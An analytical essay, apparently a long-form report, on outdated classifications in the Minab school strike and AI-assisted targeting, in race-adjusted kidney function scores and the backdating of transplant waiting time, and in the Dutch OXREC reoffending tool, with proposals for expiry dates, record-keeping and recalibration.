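Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County revised the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Reuters reported a count of 175 from the Iranian Red Crescent. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, but the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead. The named lists are the best evidence and support a total close to 157.

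### What investigators have reportedly found

A general from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command then kept it for further examination. By early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to take its place. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

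The preliminary inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that its officers had used outdated information, the New York Times reported in March. CNN's sources said in July that the information was known to be outdated at the time. Users of the Pentagon's target-development platform received alerts to verify old intelligence again, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

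These seem to have been general warnings about the age of the records. No source has said that an alert identified this building as a school. If much of the target list carried the same warning, it would have given a commander little reason to stop at Minab in particular.

Staffing cuts may also have contributed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. The cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff already knew the list was out of date. It is unknown whether the office would have reached Minab in time without the cuts.

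### The part AI played

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

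In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on its own sources, who blamed the people who compile target lists. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found a chain of failures, including compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

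The March and September accounts can both be right. People created the military label, and it was correct at the time. It became wrong years before the war, without any software misreading an image. The later reports are about why nobody caught the mistake. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, since the article lists old imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI.

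It is unknown whether Maven recommended the building or only displayed an entry that officers had already chosen. It is also unclear whether officers using Maven saw the alerts, or whether anyone skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Investigators could answer much of this from the system's records, which the public cannot examine.

Airwars has looked for Maven's effects in an older campaign. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, began by training algorithms to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. It is still secret which strikes used those algorithms, so *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relies on timing, comparing civilian harm before and after December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia. Harm increased afterwards, and the study found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

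This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths with or without new software. The looser rules could also have hidden some benefit from Maven. The study is still a reason not to assume that AI makes strikes safer, since anyone who claims that benefit would need to show it in data like these. It is less relevant to Minab, because spotting a vehicle in a video is a different task from checking an old database entry.

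Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was classifying the people in it as a threat.

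### How an old label passes for a current one

The Minab entry held the label that was correct in about 2013, but an officer planning a strike needed the label that was correct in 2026. Either label would appear as a category beside a set of coordinates, so the officer will read the old one as current unless the entry has a date and someone acts on it.

The risk that a label is wrong grows with its age, even if buildings rarely change use. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the military buildings on a list become civilian each year. Of 1,000 labels that were all correct at the start, about 10 will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. The original analysts labeled every building correctly, so an audit of how carefully they worked would not reveal these errors.

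In a slower process, people catch some of these errors by accident. An analyst who spends an afternoon on one target will probably open a recent photograph to decide where the missile should land, and may notice a playground. Software that assembles a strike plan from the existing entry removes this chance to notice the error, even if nobody meant to remove a check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies current practice can speed up such errors.

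In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official described another gap. After analysts enter a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider striking it. That leaves the check dependent on having enough time for the final review, which is most likely to fail at the start of a war, when commanders consider thousands of old entries at once.

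### Expiry dates and blocks

Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

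Using AI this way makes sense, because software can compare old and new images of thousands of sites far faster than analysts can. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A flag raised in Maven could therefore end up like the analyst's 2019 note, unless someone is responsible for transferring it to those databases. It is also unclear from the reported changes whether a strike would be blocked if the target's information had not been refreshed, or whether the system would only issue another warning.

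A better system would start by storing with every label the date of the newest evidence for it, rather than the date of the latest review. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times, so a date updated at each review would have made an old mistake look current. The entry should also name the evidence, so that a later analyst can tell whether the label was checked against a new photograph or only signed off by a colleague.

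The military would then set a maximum age for the labels on each type of target, because a mobile launcher may leave within hours, while a runway will probably still be a runway next year. If planners will accept one wrong label in 100, and 1% of buildings of a given type change use each year, the limit for that type is one year. If 5% change use each year, the limit is about ten weeks. Planners could estimate these rates by rechecking a random sample of old entries. They should set shorter limits where a mistake would kill many people, such as in a town.

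Once a label passes its time limit, the system should change it from "military" to "unverified" and block the coordinates from entering a strike plan. An analyst could lift the block by examining recent evidence and recording what the building is used for now. Hiding the old label from the analyst until after this review would help. The imagery used for Minab was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the murals were already there. An analyst who expected a naval facility could still have mistaken the school for one.

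Commanders bypassed the warnings they had, and they might bypass a block too. A commander could order staff to switch it off, or press analysts so hard that they approve hundreds of entries after a glance. No software setting can restrain leaders who are determined to skip verification. But a block can prevent a busy headquarters from skipping verification by default, because lifting a block requires someone to act and leave a record, while ignoring a warning takes no effort. The design could make the block harder to lift by requiring a written reason for each building and approval from an officer who is not responsible for supplying targets. It would also need enough analysts to do the checks, and staffing cuts would make that difficult.

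Blocking a strike until someone reviews the target would let some real targets escape. That risk is highest for weapons that move, and analysts were already updating the records on those first. The Minab compound had been in the same place for more than a decade. Satellites had photographed people gathered in the schoolyard in December 2025, so analysts could have checked the site's current use before the war started.

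### Presuming civilian status in case of doubt

A system also needs a rule for how to treat a building while its label is unverified. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, has one. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 50 similarly requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, points out that the Pentagon's own manual also includes a presumption that schools are civilian.

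The presumption works well as a default because officers who wrongly treat a barracks as civilian can check it and strike later, whereas no later correction helps the people inside a school that was struck as a barracks. The rule also requires the side that wants to attack to find the evidence. Pupils in Minab had no way to learn that their school was on a list, let alone ask for it to be removed.

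The presumption alone, however, would probably not have saved them. It applies only in case of doubt, and officers who read "military" in an official database may have had none. An expiry date would create that doubt, because nobody could treat the question as settled once the label had lapsed. The presumption also covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and a building recorded as a naval facility does not look like one. Treating every object with an expired label as civilian would therefore go somewhat further than Article 52.

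Article 57 of the same treaty supports this view. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Just Security argues that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with that duty when the site is fixed and recent images are available. The analysis also distinguishes this failure from a war crime, which would generally require proof of intent. On that reading, officers can break the law by failing to recheck a target, even if they all sincerely believed the label.

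## Race in kidney function scores and the return of lost waiting time

Officials can sometimes correct a wrong classification long after it was made. For about two decades, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with equations that gave Black patients a higher score than other patients with the same blood test results. The higher score delayed the date from which many of them could start waiting for a transplant. The national transplant system banned the race adjustment in 2022, and in 2023 it ordered hospitals to find the patients whom the adjustment had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. Unlike Lavender, the equation is a fixed formula that does not learn from past cases. The comparison is still useful for AI systems because an institution removed a contested category from a score and then corrected past decisions that had relied on it.

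### How the score starts the clock

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories measure the level of creatinine in the blood, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A formula converts that level into an estimated rate, or eGFR, in millilitres per minute. A higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

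The eGFR helps determine when a patient's wait for a donated kidney officially begins. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) maintains the national waiting list, and a federal court quotes its rule for adults in FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*. Waiting time starts on the day a hospital registers the patient if the eGFR is 20 or less, or on the later day when it falls to 20. It can also start on the day the patient began regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, even if that was before registration. The earliest of these dates counts. Each day of waiting is worth 1/365 of a point in the ranking for a kidney, in which waiting time is the main factor.

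A 2009 version of the formula, known as CKD-EPI, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the rest of the formula gives 18 for both. The patient who is not Black has an eGFR of 18 and can start waiting, but the Black patient's eGFR is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so he has to get sicker before he can start.

The multiplier had the same effect as a lower cut-off for Black patients, who reached a score of 20 only when their unadjusted score had fallen to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If a patient's kidneys lose 2 mL/min a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months, and none of that time counts as waiting time unless dialysis begins first. The transplant rules contained no separate threshold for Black patients. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has long run the OPTN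 under contract, has argued in court that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

### The argument over the multiplier

A 1999 equation added race to the formula and raised Black patients' scores by 21%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh et al., 2026) quotes the original justification: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". More muscle releases more creatinine, so a muscular person with healthy kidneys can have a high creatinine level. The multiplier was supposed to stop doctors from mistaking this for kidney disease.

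Studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine in Black participants, and researchers attributed it to greater muscle mass, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. Critics call that explanation a stereotype. The finding itself is also open to doubt because some of the studies included few Black patients, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) points out. Even if the average difference was real, the formula didn't account for each patient's muscle mass, so a frail Black patient got the same increase as a Black weightlifter, while a white weightlifter got none.

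The formula also required a yes-or-no answer about whether a patient was Black, even though there often isn't one. UNOS acknowledged in 2022 that the calculators offered only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for people of mixed race. A patient with one Black parent could therefore score 18 or 20.9 depending on which box a clerk ticked.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in kidney function scores. Some specialists thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others thought it was unscientific to divide patients into two racial groups and ignore ancestry and social circumstances. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex.

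The OPTN made race-free formulas compulsory for its waiting list on 27 July 2022. Other uses have been slower to change. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free scores for medication decisions.

### Backdating the queue

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the 2022 rule did not help Black patients who were already on the list. Their future test results would not include the multiplier, but their start dates still reflected it. In December 2022 the OPTN's board voted unanimously to correct those dates, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023.

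The OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) contains the current text of the policy. A candidate qualifies for an earlier waiting time start date if the hospital has registered them as Black or African American and can document an eGFR that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it. The hospital can submit either a laboratory report with both figures or the old score with a recalculation. A physician or surgeon signs the application, and the OPTN moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of the test.

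By 3 January 2024, hospitals had to check whether each Black candidate on their lists qualified, apply to restore lost waiting time for those who did, and tell all their kidney candidates, of any race, about the policy. They must still check each new patient they register.

Dexter Welch, a Black patient in Tennessee, learned that he had kidney disease in 2010 and began dialysis on 24 April 2018. His hospital registered him in 2019 and counted his waiting time from the first day of dialysis. In late 2023 the hospital found a test from 11 September 2011 that gave a kidney function score of 23 with the race multiplier and 19 without it. The OPTN credited him with the 2,417 days between that test and the start of dialysis, which added 6.62 points to his ranking. By then the credit could not get him a kidney, because the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 due to his poor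 health.

Some patients never heard whether their hospital had found anything. Since September 2025, hospitals have had to write down how they confirm a candidate's race and which records they search, and tell every candidate whether they qualify. Poff (2025), in a briefing to the OPTN's board under the same title, records that several committees objected to the requirement to go back and notify everyone registered since January 2024, saying it would strain staff and divert resources from other work. The committee behind the proposal kept the requirement but gave hospitals a year to comply.

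### Effects on transplants

In the largest evaluation, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black, from January 2022 to June 2025. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a policy and tests whether the outcome jumps or changes direction when the policy begins. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had received credit for lost waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years.

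When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The change among all other candidates was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. This comparison strengthens the result, because a general improvement in transplant services in January 2023 should have raised both rates. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues used a different statistical method on 166,099 adults and also found a rise only among Black candidates. They found no difference between the groups in deaths on the waiting list.

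Of the candidates who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period. The policy did not cause all of these transplants, since some patients would have reached the top of the list anyway.

The gain has also levelled off. After the initial jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. At that pace, a gain of 5.3 would disappear in a little over four years. But the rate among other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline does not suggest that Black candidates were losing ground relative to them. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the curve flattened because the policy had repaid a historical debt. This is plausible because a backdated patient moves up the list only once and leaves it after a transplant.

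It is less clear whether the gain reduced other patients' access to transplants. With a fixed supply of kidneys, moving some people up the list means others wait longer. An editorial published with the study said its data debunked that worry. Khazanchi was more careful, telling Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that the result may reflect a growing supply of kidneys. In that case, other patients received no fewer transplants than in earlier years, but possibly fewer than they would have without the policy. This would not make backdating unfair if they had held the lost places only because of the multiplier.

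### Patients without old records

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some of the rest probably lost time to the formula but cannot prove it. Others probably lost none, because a person who first learns of kidney disease when the kidneys fail goes straight onto dialysis and may never have had a score between 20 and 24.

Obayemi and colleagues looked at what happened to 274 Black patients on the waiting list at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois.

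| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 | 40% |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 | 38% |
| Already transplanted | 26 | 9% |
| Removed from the list | 26 | 9% |
| Died | 9 | 3% |

The study describes all 274 patients as eligible, but UNOS had flagged them for review because they were Black. The 104 without records therefore include both people whose test results were in another clinic's files and people who never had a qualifying test. The study's data don't show how many were in each group. Staff searched the hospital's own electronic records by hand, but a patient's earlier tests might have been done at a family doctor's office, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory. In two other single-centre studies, 26% and 54% of patients received credit. Some of that difference may come from how thoroughly each hospital searched for records.

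The policy therefore favours Black patients who had regular medical care. A Black patient who could not afford a doctor in 2015 has no test results from that year, so he gets no waiting time back for it, however ill he was. Jesse Schold, who led a separate national study, told Glasgow (*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, 2026) that people with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. Khazanchi has suggested that some inequities may be getting slightly worse as a result.

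### Accuracy and cystatin C

Dropping race could make the score less accurate. If Black patients have somewhat more creatinine, on average, than other patients whose kidneys work equally well, a single formula will tend to underestimate Black patients' kidney function and overestimate other patients'. Underestimating a Black patient's kidney function would start their waiting time for a transplant slightly early, and it could lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of medication.

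The rise in transplants does not answer this objection, because moving people up a waiting list gets them transplants sooner whether or not the new score is more accurate. A better reply is that the multiplier could at most correct an average. It raised every Black patient's score by the same percentage, including the scores of patients whose creatinine needed no correction, and the people it harmed could not opt out. This does not show that the race-free equation is more accurate for most patients. Testing that requires studies that measure filtration directly, and people who accept the same measurements can still disagree about which errors matter most.

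Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the choice less stark. The kidneys filter out this protein too, and its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. In a 2012 equation that combined the two markers, the race adjustment was 8%, down from 16% in the equation that used creatinine alone. This suggests that race had partly been a proxy for something that creatinine measures badly. A patient whose creatinine may be misleading can have the cystatin C test without being asked their race. The test is little help in correcting past scores, though, because a cystatin C level can't be worked out from an old blood test that measured only creatinine.

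### A remedy that selects by race

The new score does not use race, but only candidates registered as Black can get waiting time back. HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the OPTN, explains that other candidates "did not have a race-inclusive calculation" and so lost no time because of it. On this view, race identifies the people laboratories applied the multiplier to, just as a recall notice identifies cars by model and year.

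The OPTN never collected data on which equation produced a score, so it uses the race recorded in its own database to decide who qualifies. But the harm depended on how a laboratory or doctor had classified the patient years earlier, and the two records can differ. HRSA accepts that someone registered under several races, including Black, may have had the adjustment. A person whom a laboratory treated as Black but a transplant hospital registered as white would not qualify. The OPTN could instead ask for proof of which figure the doctor had used. That would reflect the harm more closely, but such proof is even harder to find than an old blood test.

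Backdating can also give a patient more waiting time than the ordinary rule would. A white patient who had a score of 19 in 2011, started dialysis in 2018 and joined the list in 2019, as Welch did, would have waiting time only from 2018. Backdating Welch's waiting time to 2011 assumes that his doctors would have registered him then if they had seen a 19 instead of a 23. Nobody can know that, and requiring proof would exclude almost everyone. The policy gives the benefit of the doubt to the patient whose score the multiplier had raised. That is defensible, but it gives critics a stronger argument than the policy's mention of race does.

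The Trump administration sides with those critics. In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published a rule stating that decisions about allocating and transplanting organs "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026). The rule governs a payment programme for transplant hospitals, and it removed a voluntary option for them to submit health equity plans, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026). The conservative group America First Legal, which had commented on the rule, also sued in 2025 for government records on race in transplant policy. No reported lawsuit or federal order appears to target backdating itself.

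The lawsuits that have reached judges come from Black patients who say the multiplier harmed them. In February 2025 the Tennessee court ruled against Welch on his federal civil rights claim against UNOS, according to midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025). The court found that UNOS is a paid contractor and does not receive federal assistance, but it let his discrimination claims against the hospital continue. In February 2026 a Georgia judge allowed a similar federal claim against UNOS to proceed, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. That month a Los Angeles judge was considering whether to let another case go forward on behalf of thousands of patients, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). Even after a patient's waiting time is returned, the dispute over compensation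 for the years before continues.

### Why repair was possible

Hospitals could recalculate old kidney function scores because they still had the inputs. Medical records ordinarily include creatinine, age and sex, and a hospital with these can calculate a race-free score for a test from 2011 in seconds. The old equations are public, so it can also calculate what the patient's score would have been at the time. To do the same with a learned model, the operator would need to have saved the input features as they were on the day of the decision and the version of the model used that day. Without that version, the operator could reclassify people under the new definition but could not tell whom the old definition had harmed.

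Obayemi and colleagues mention reports that clinics and health systems erased old results calculated with race. Deleting a discredited score can destroy a patient's only proof that it delayed them. An organisation that changes a definition should keep the old results, mark them as superseded and store the inputs with them.

Restoring lost waiting time also required a body with authority over the waiting list. The OPTN could order every kidney programme in the country to search its files, and it could change a patient's start date itself. If each hospital had run its own list, a patient's credit might have depended on whether that hospital agreed that the multiplier was a mistake. HRSA is preparing a regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain OPTN policies for the first time. If the backdating policy is among them, a secretary who supports it could penalise hospitals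 that do not search their files.

Lost waiting time is unusually easy to give back because it is stored as a date in a database. The OPTN could restore 2,417 days to Welch's record, but it could not restore the health he had when those days might have got him a kidney.

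## Reoffending scores after the rules around them change

The scores that courts and probation services use forecast what a person will do over months or years, so nobody can check a score when it is given, whereas a doctor could, with some effort, measure what a kidney score estimates on the same day. American jurisdictions use these forecasts as an alternative to money bail, and to help decide how long prison terms should be and how closely people are supervised afterwards, according to the California Law Review article *Judging Risk*.

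### From a case file to "high risk"

A typical example is OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which Dutch probation officers used more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, mostly to advise prosecutors and courts. The officer enters 13 facts about a suspect or convicted person, such as age, sex, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. Each answer has a fixed weight. In the forecast of violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. A formula converts the total into a percentage, which two cut-offs classify as "low", "medium" or "high". The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security describes these steps in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("Risky use of algorithms").

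In the report's fictional example, a man has a 36% chance of committing any new offence within two years and a 25% chance within one year. His chances of committing a violent offence over the same periods are 7% and 5%. The software labels his general risk "medium" and his risk of violence "low".

So his category depends first on which outcome the tool predicts. The Inspectorate found 97 published Dutch judgments that cited OXREC, all of which cited its forecast of any reoffending, a category that covers far more than violence. American pretrial tools may count a new arrest or a missed hearing instead. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, while convictions leave out crimes that nobody proved. Missed hearings include people who fled as well as people who forgot the date or had no transport. Kentucky's tool rated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. A local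 manager of the Bail Project, a charity that helps defendants, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients return to court when the organisation assists them.

The time window matters too. The fictional man's chance of any offence within one year is 25%, which is below OXREC's 30% cut-off, so he would be low risk on that figure. A longer window can only raise the percentage, so an agency that lengthens it without moving the cut-offs will put more people in the top category. A two-year forecast is also of little use to a judge deciding whether to detain someone until a trial in three months.

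"High" also implies a comparison with other people. Almost half of former Dutch prisoners come back into contact with the justice system within two years, against about 34% of people who had community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026). A 40% forecast is therefore below average for the first group and above average for the second. OXREC's developers derived its weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they scaled every forecast down by the same factor before the probation service adopted it in 2018. The same Dutch case file then produced a lower percentage than before.

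The cut-offs vary between tools and between crimes. A 25% forecast counts as low on OXREC's scale for any offence and medium on its scale for violence. On the STATIC-99R, which Dutch officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, "high" starts at 19.6%. A lower cut-off makes sense for a graver crime, but officers who use the STATIC-99R see the points for each question and the category, not the percentage chance of reoffending, and the Inspectorate warns that they may misread the category.

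Critics in Cook County, Illinois, question whether the cut-off for a risk label can be so low that the label misleads. The director of a Chicago bail fund said that 1% of the people whom the county's tool flagged for violence were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with 0.5% of those it did not flag, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. By those figures, flagged people were rearrested for violence at twice the rate of unflagged people, but 99 out of 100 were not rearrested for violence. The word "risk" is consistent with both facts, but a judge who hears only the label may assume a much higher rate. Judges may also read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black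 defendants.

### Zombie predictions

A reoffending tool learns its weights from people who went through the system under earlier rules. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article on American bail reform, Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued that tools trained before a reform cannot account for its benefits. Such tools make what Koepke and Robinson called "zombie predictions", which reflect conditions before the reform and tend to overstate risk.

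Suppose a county trained its tool when 20% of released defendants missed a hearing, then began sending text reminders, and the rate fell to 12%. For the next 1,000 defendants, the tool still predicts an average risk of 20%, or 200 missed hearings, but only 120 happen. The forecast stays the same because the tool relies on the defendants' files, which the reminders didn't change.

The right fix depends on whom the reminders helped. Say the tool gave half of the 1,000 people a 30% chance of missing a hearing and the other half 10%. If reminders cut everyone's risk by two-fifths, the real rates are now 18% and 6%, and the county can correct the tool by multiplying every forecast by 0.6. But perhaps the reminders helped only forgetful people, most of whom had the higher score, and the real rates are 14% and 10%. The total is 120 missed hearings in both cases, but in the second, multiplying by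 0.6 would make the forecasts too high for the first half and too low for the second half, so the county would have to retrain the tool to get new weights. Until the county fixes the tool, a judge who detains everyone above 25% will detain 500 people whose real chance of missing a hearing is 18% or less.

The AUC (area under the curve), a common test of accuracy, could fail to reveal the problem because it measures how well a score ranks people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that everyone who missed a hearing had a higher score than everyone who attended. If reminders cut all risks by two-fifths, the AUC in this example falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, even though every forecast is two-thirds too high. The county would need to check calibration by comparing the predicted rate with the actual one.

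Old tools may also understate risk, even if reminders help each person. This could happen if the reform leads judges to release people they would previously have detained for reasons not in the records. The released group may then become riskier than its records suggest.

### The suspension of OXREC

The Dutch probation service never retrained OXREC, although it had been collecting suitable data since 2018. By 2025, the Swedish data used to set the tool's weights were 16 to 24 years old, and officers were applying it to unconvicted suspects as well as prisoners. Eleven of its 13 variables were also defined differently in the Netherlands. In the Swedish data, for example, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch test,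 and the researchers who ran the Dutch test thought the different definitions might have contributed to the drop.

The service had also dropped two original variables without retraining the model. It stopped asking about migration background to avoid ethnic discrimination, but the formula then gave everyone 30.75% of that variable's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The other variable was severe mental illness. The service recorded everyone as not having it, which made the forecasts too low for people with psychosis.

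The Inspectorate also found software errors. Since 2018 the program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which raised the forecasts for people outside prison and lowered them for prisoners. The weight for drug misuse in general reoffending was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571.

To measure the combined effect, inspectors ran all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the service's version and the developers' published formula. For general reoffending, the service's version gave a different category in about 21% of combinations, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violence, it gave a different category in about 6%. Many of these combinations may not describe any real person, so the results do not show that 21% of people got the wrong category. The comparison also treats the published formula as correct, including its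 old Swedish weights, so it is little help in judging how much harm the outdated data did.

Officers' final judgements agreed with OXREC in 78% of cases. Some of those judgements would have agreed anyway, but a training podcast had told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

The service paused OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report appeared, and plans to resume using it after repairs. The state secretary regretted the errors but told parliament that nobody could establish whether officers would have given different advice without them, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). American transplant hospitals could correct kidney scores more easily, because a rule tied each patient's start date directly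 to the score.

The probation service had argued that OXREC is not AI because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate disagreed and classed it as a high-risk AI system, which would have to meet most of the EU AI Act's requirements from August 2030. The case prompted *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, in which Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins.

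### When a score changes the outcome

Text reminders change outcomes whether or not a court uses a risk tool. In performative prediction, which is related to Hacking's looping effects, a score changes the outcome it predicts because officials act on it. A man may lose his job if a judge detains him because of a high score, and EenVandaag describes work as a major factor in whether convicted people reoffend.

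Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model in use. If an agency deploys model h, the resulting features and outcomes follow a distribution D(h). Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the last one helped to produce, deploying it, and repeating. A model h is performatively stable if retraining gives back the same model, or formally if

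h minimises E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over all available models f, with (X, Y) drawn from D(h)

where X stands for the features, Y for the outcome and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. No other model would fit the data produced under h any better.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simple case in which one part of the outcome is independent of the model and another part is proportional to the prediction. Suppose, for example, that 20% of a group would reoffend if nobody scored them, and that harsh treatment adds half the predicted rate to that 20%. A forecast of 20% then leads to a reoffending rate of 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, and 35% reoffend. The next forecast is 35%, and 37.5% reoffend. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge on 40%.

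At that point the model is perfectly calibrated and drift detectors raise no alert, but half of the reoffending happens because of how officials respond to the score. If officials instead used the score to offer housing or treatment, and each predicted percentage point removed half a point of reoffending, the sequence would settle at about 13%. The model would be just as stable, with a third as many people reoffending.

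A stable model can also preserve unequal treatment. Suppose two groups would each reoffend at a rate of 20% without a score, and the model's features distinguish them. If officials ignore the score for one group and respond harshly to it for the other, retraining settles the forecasts at 20% for the first and 40% for the second. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find the model accurate for both. Stevenson's account of how judges read "moderate risk" makes such a split conceivable, though it does not show that their reading made anyone reoffend.

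Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means the lowest possible error on the data that results from using the model. An optimal model could be just as unfair as a stable one, because a forecast can become accurate by pushing people towards the predicted outcome.

### The case for monitoring and retraining

The Inspectorate had good reason to recommend regular validation and retraining for OXREC. An agency that retrains on recent outcomes does not have to foresee every reform or work out whom each one helped. In the reminders example, the county could tell from a few months of new hearings whether to scale its forecasts down or replace the weights.

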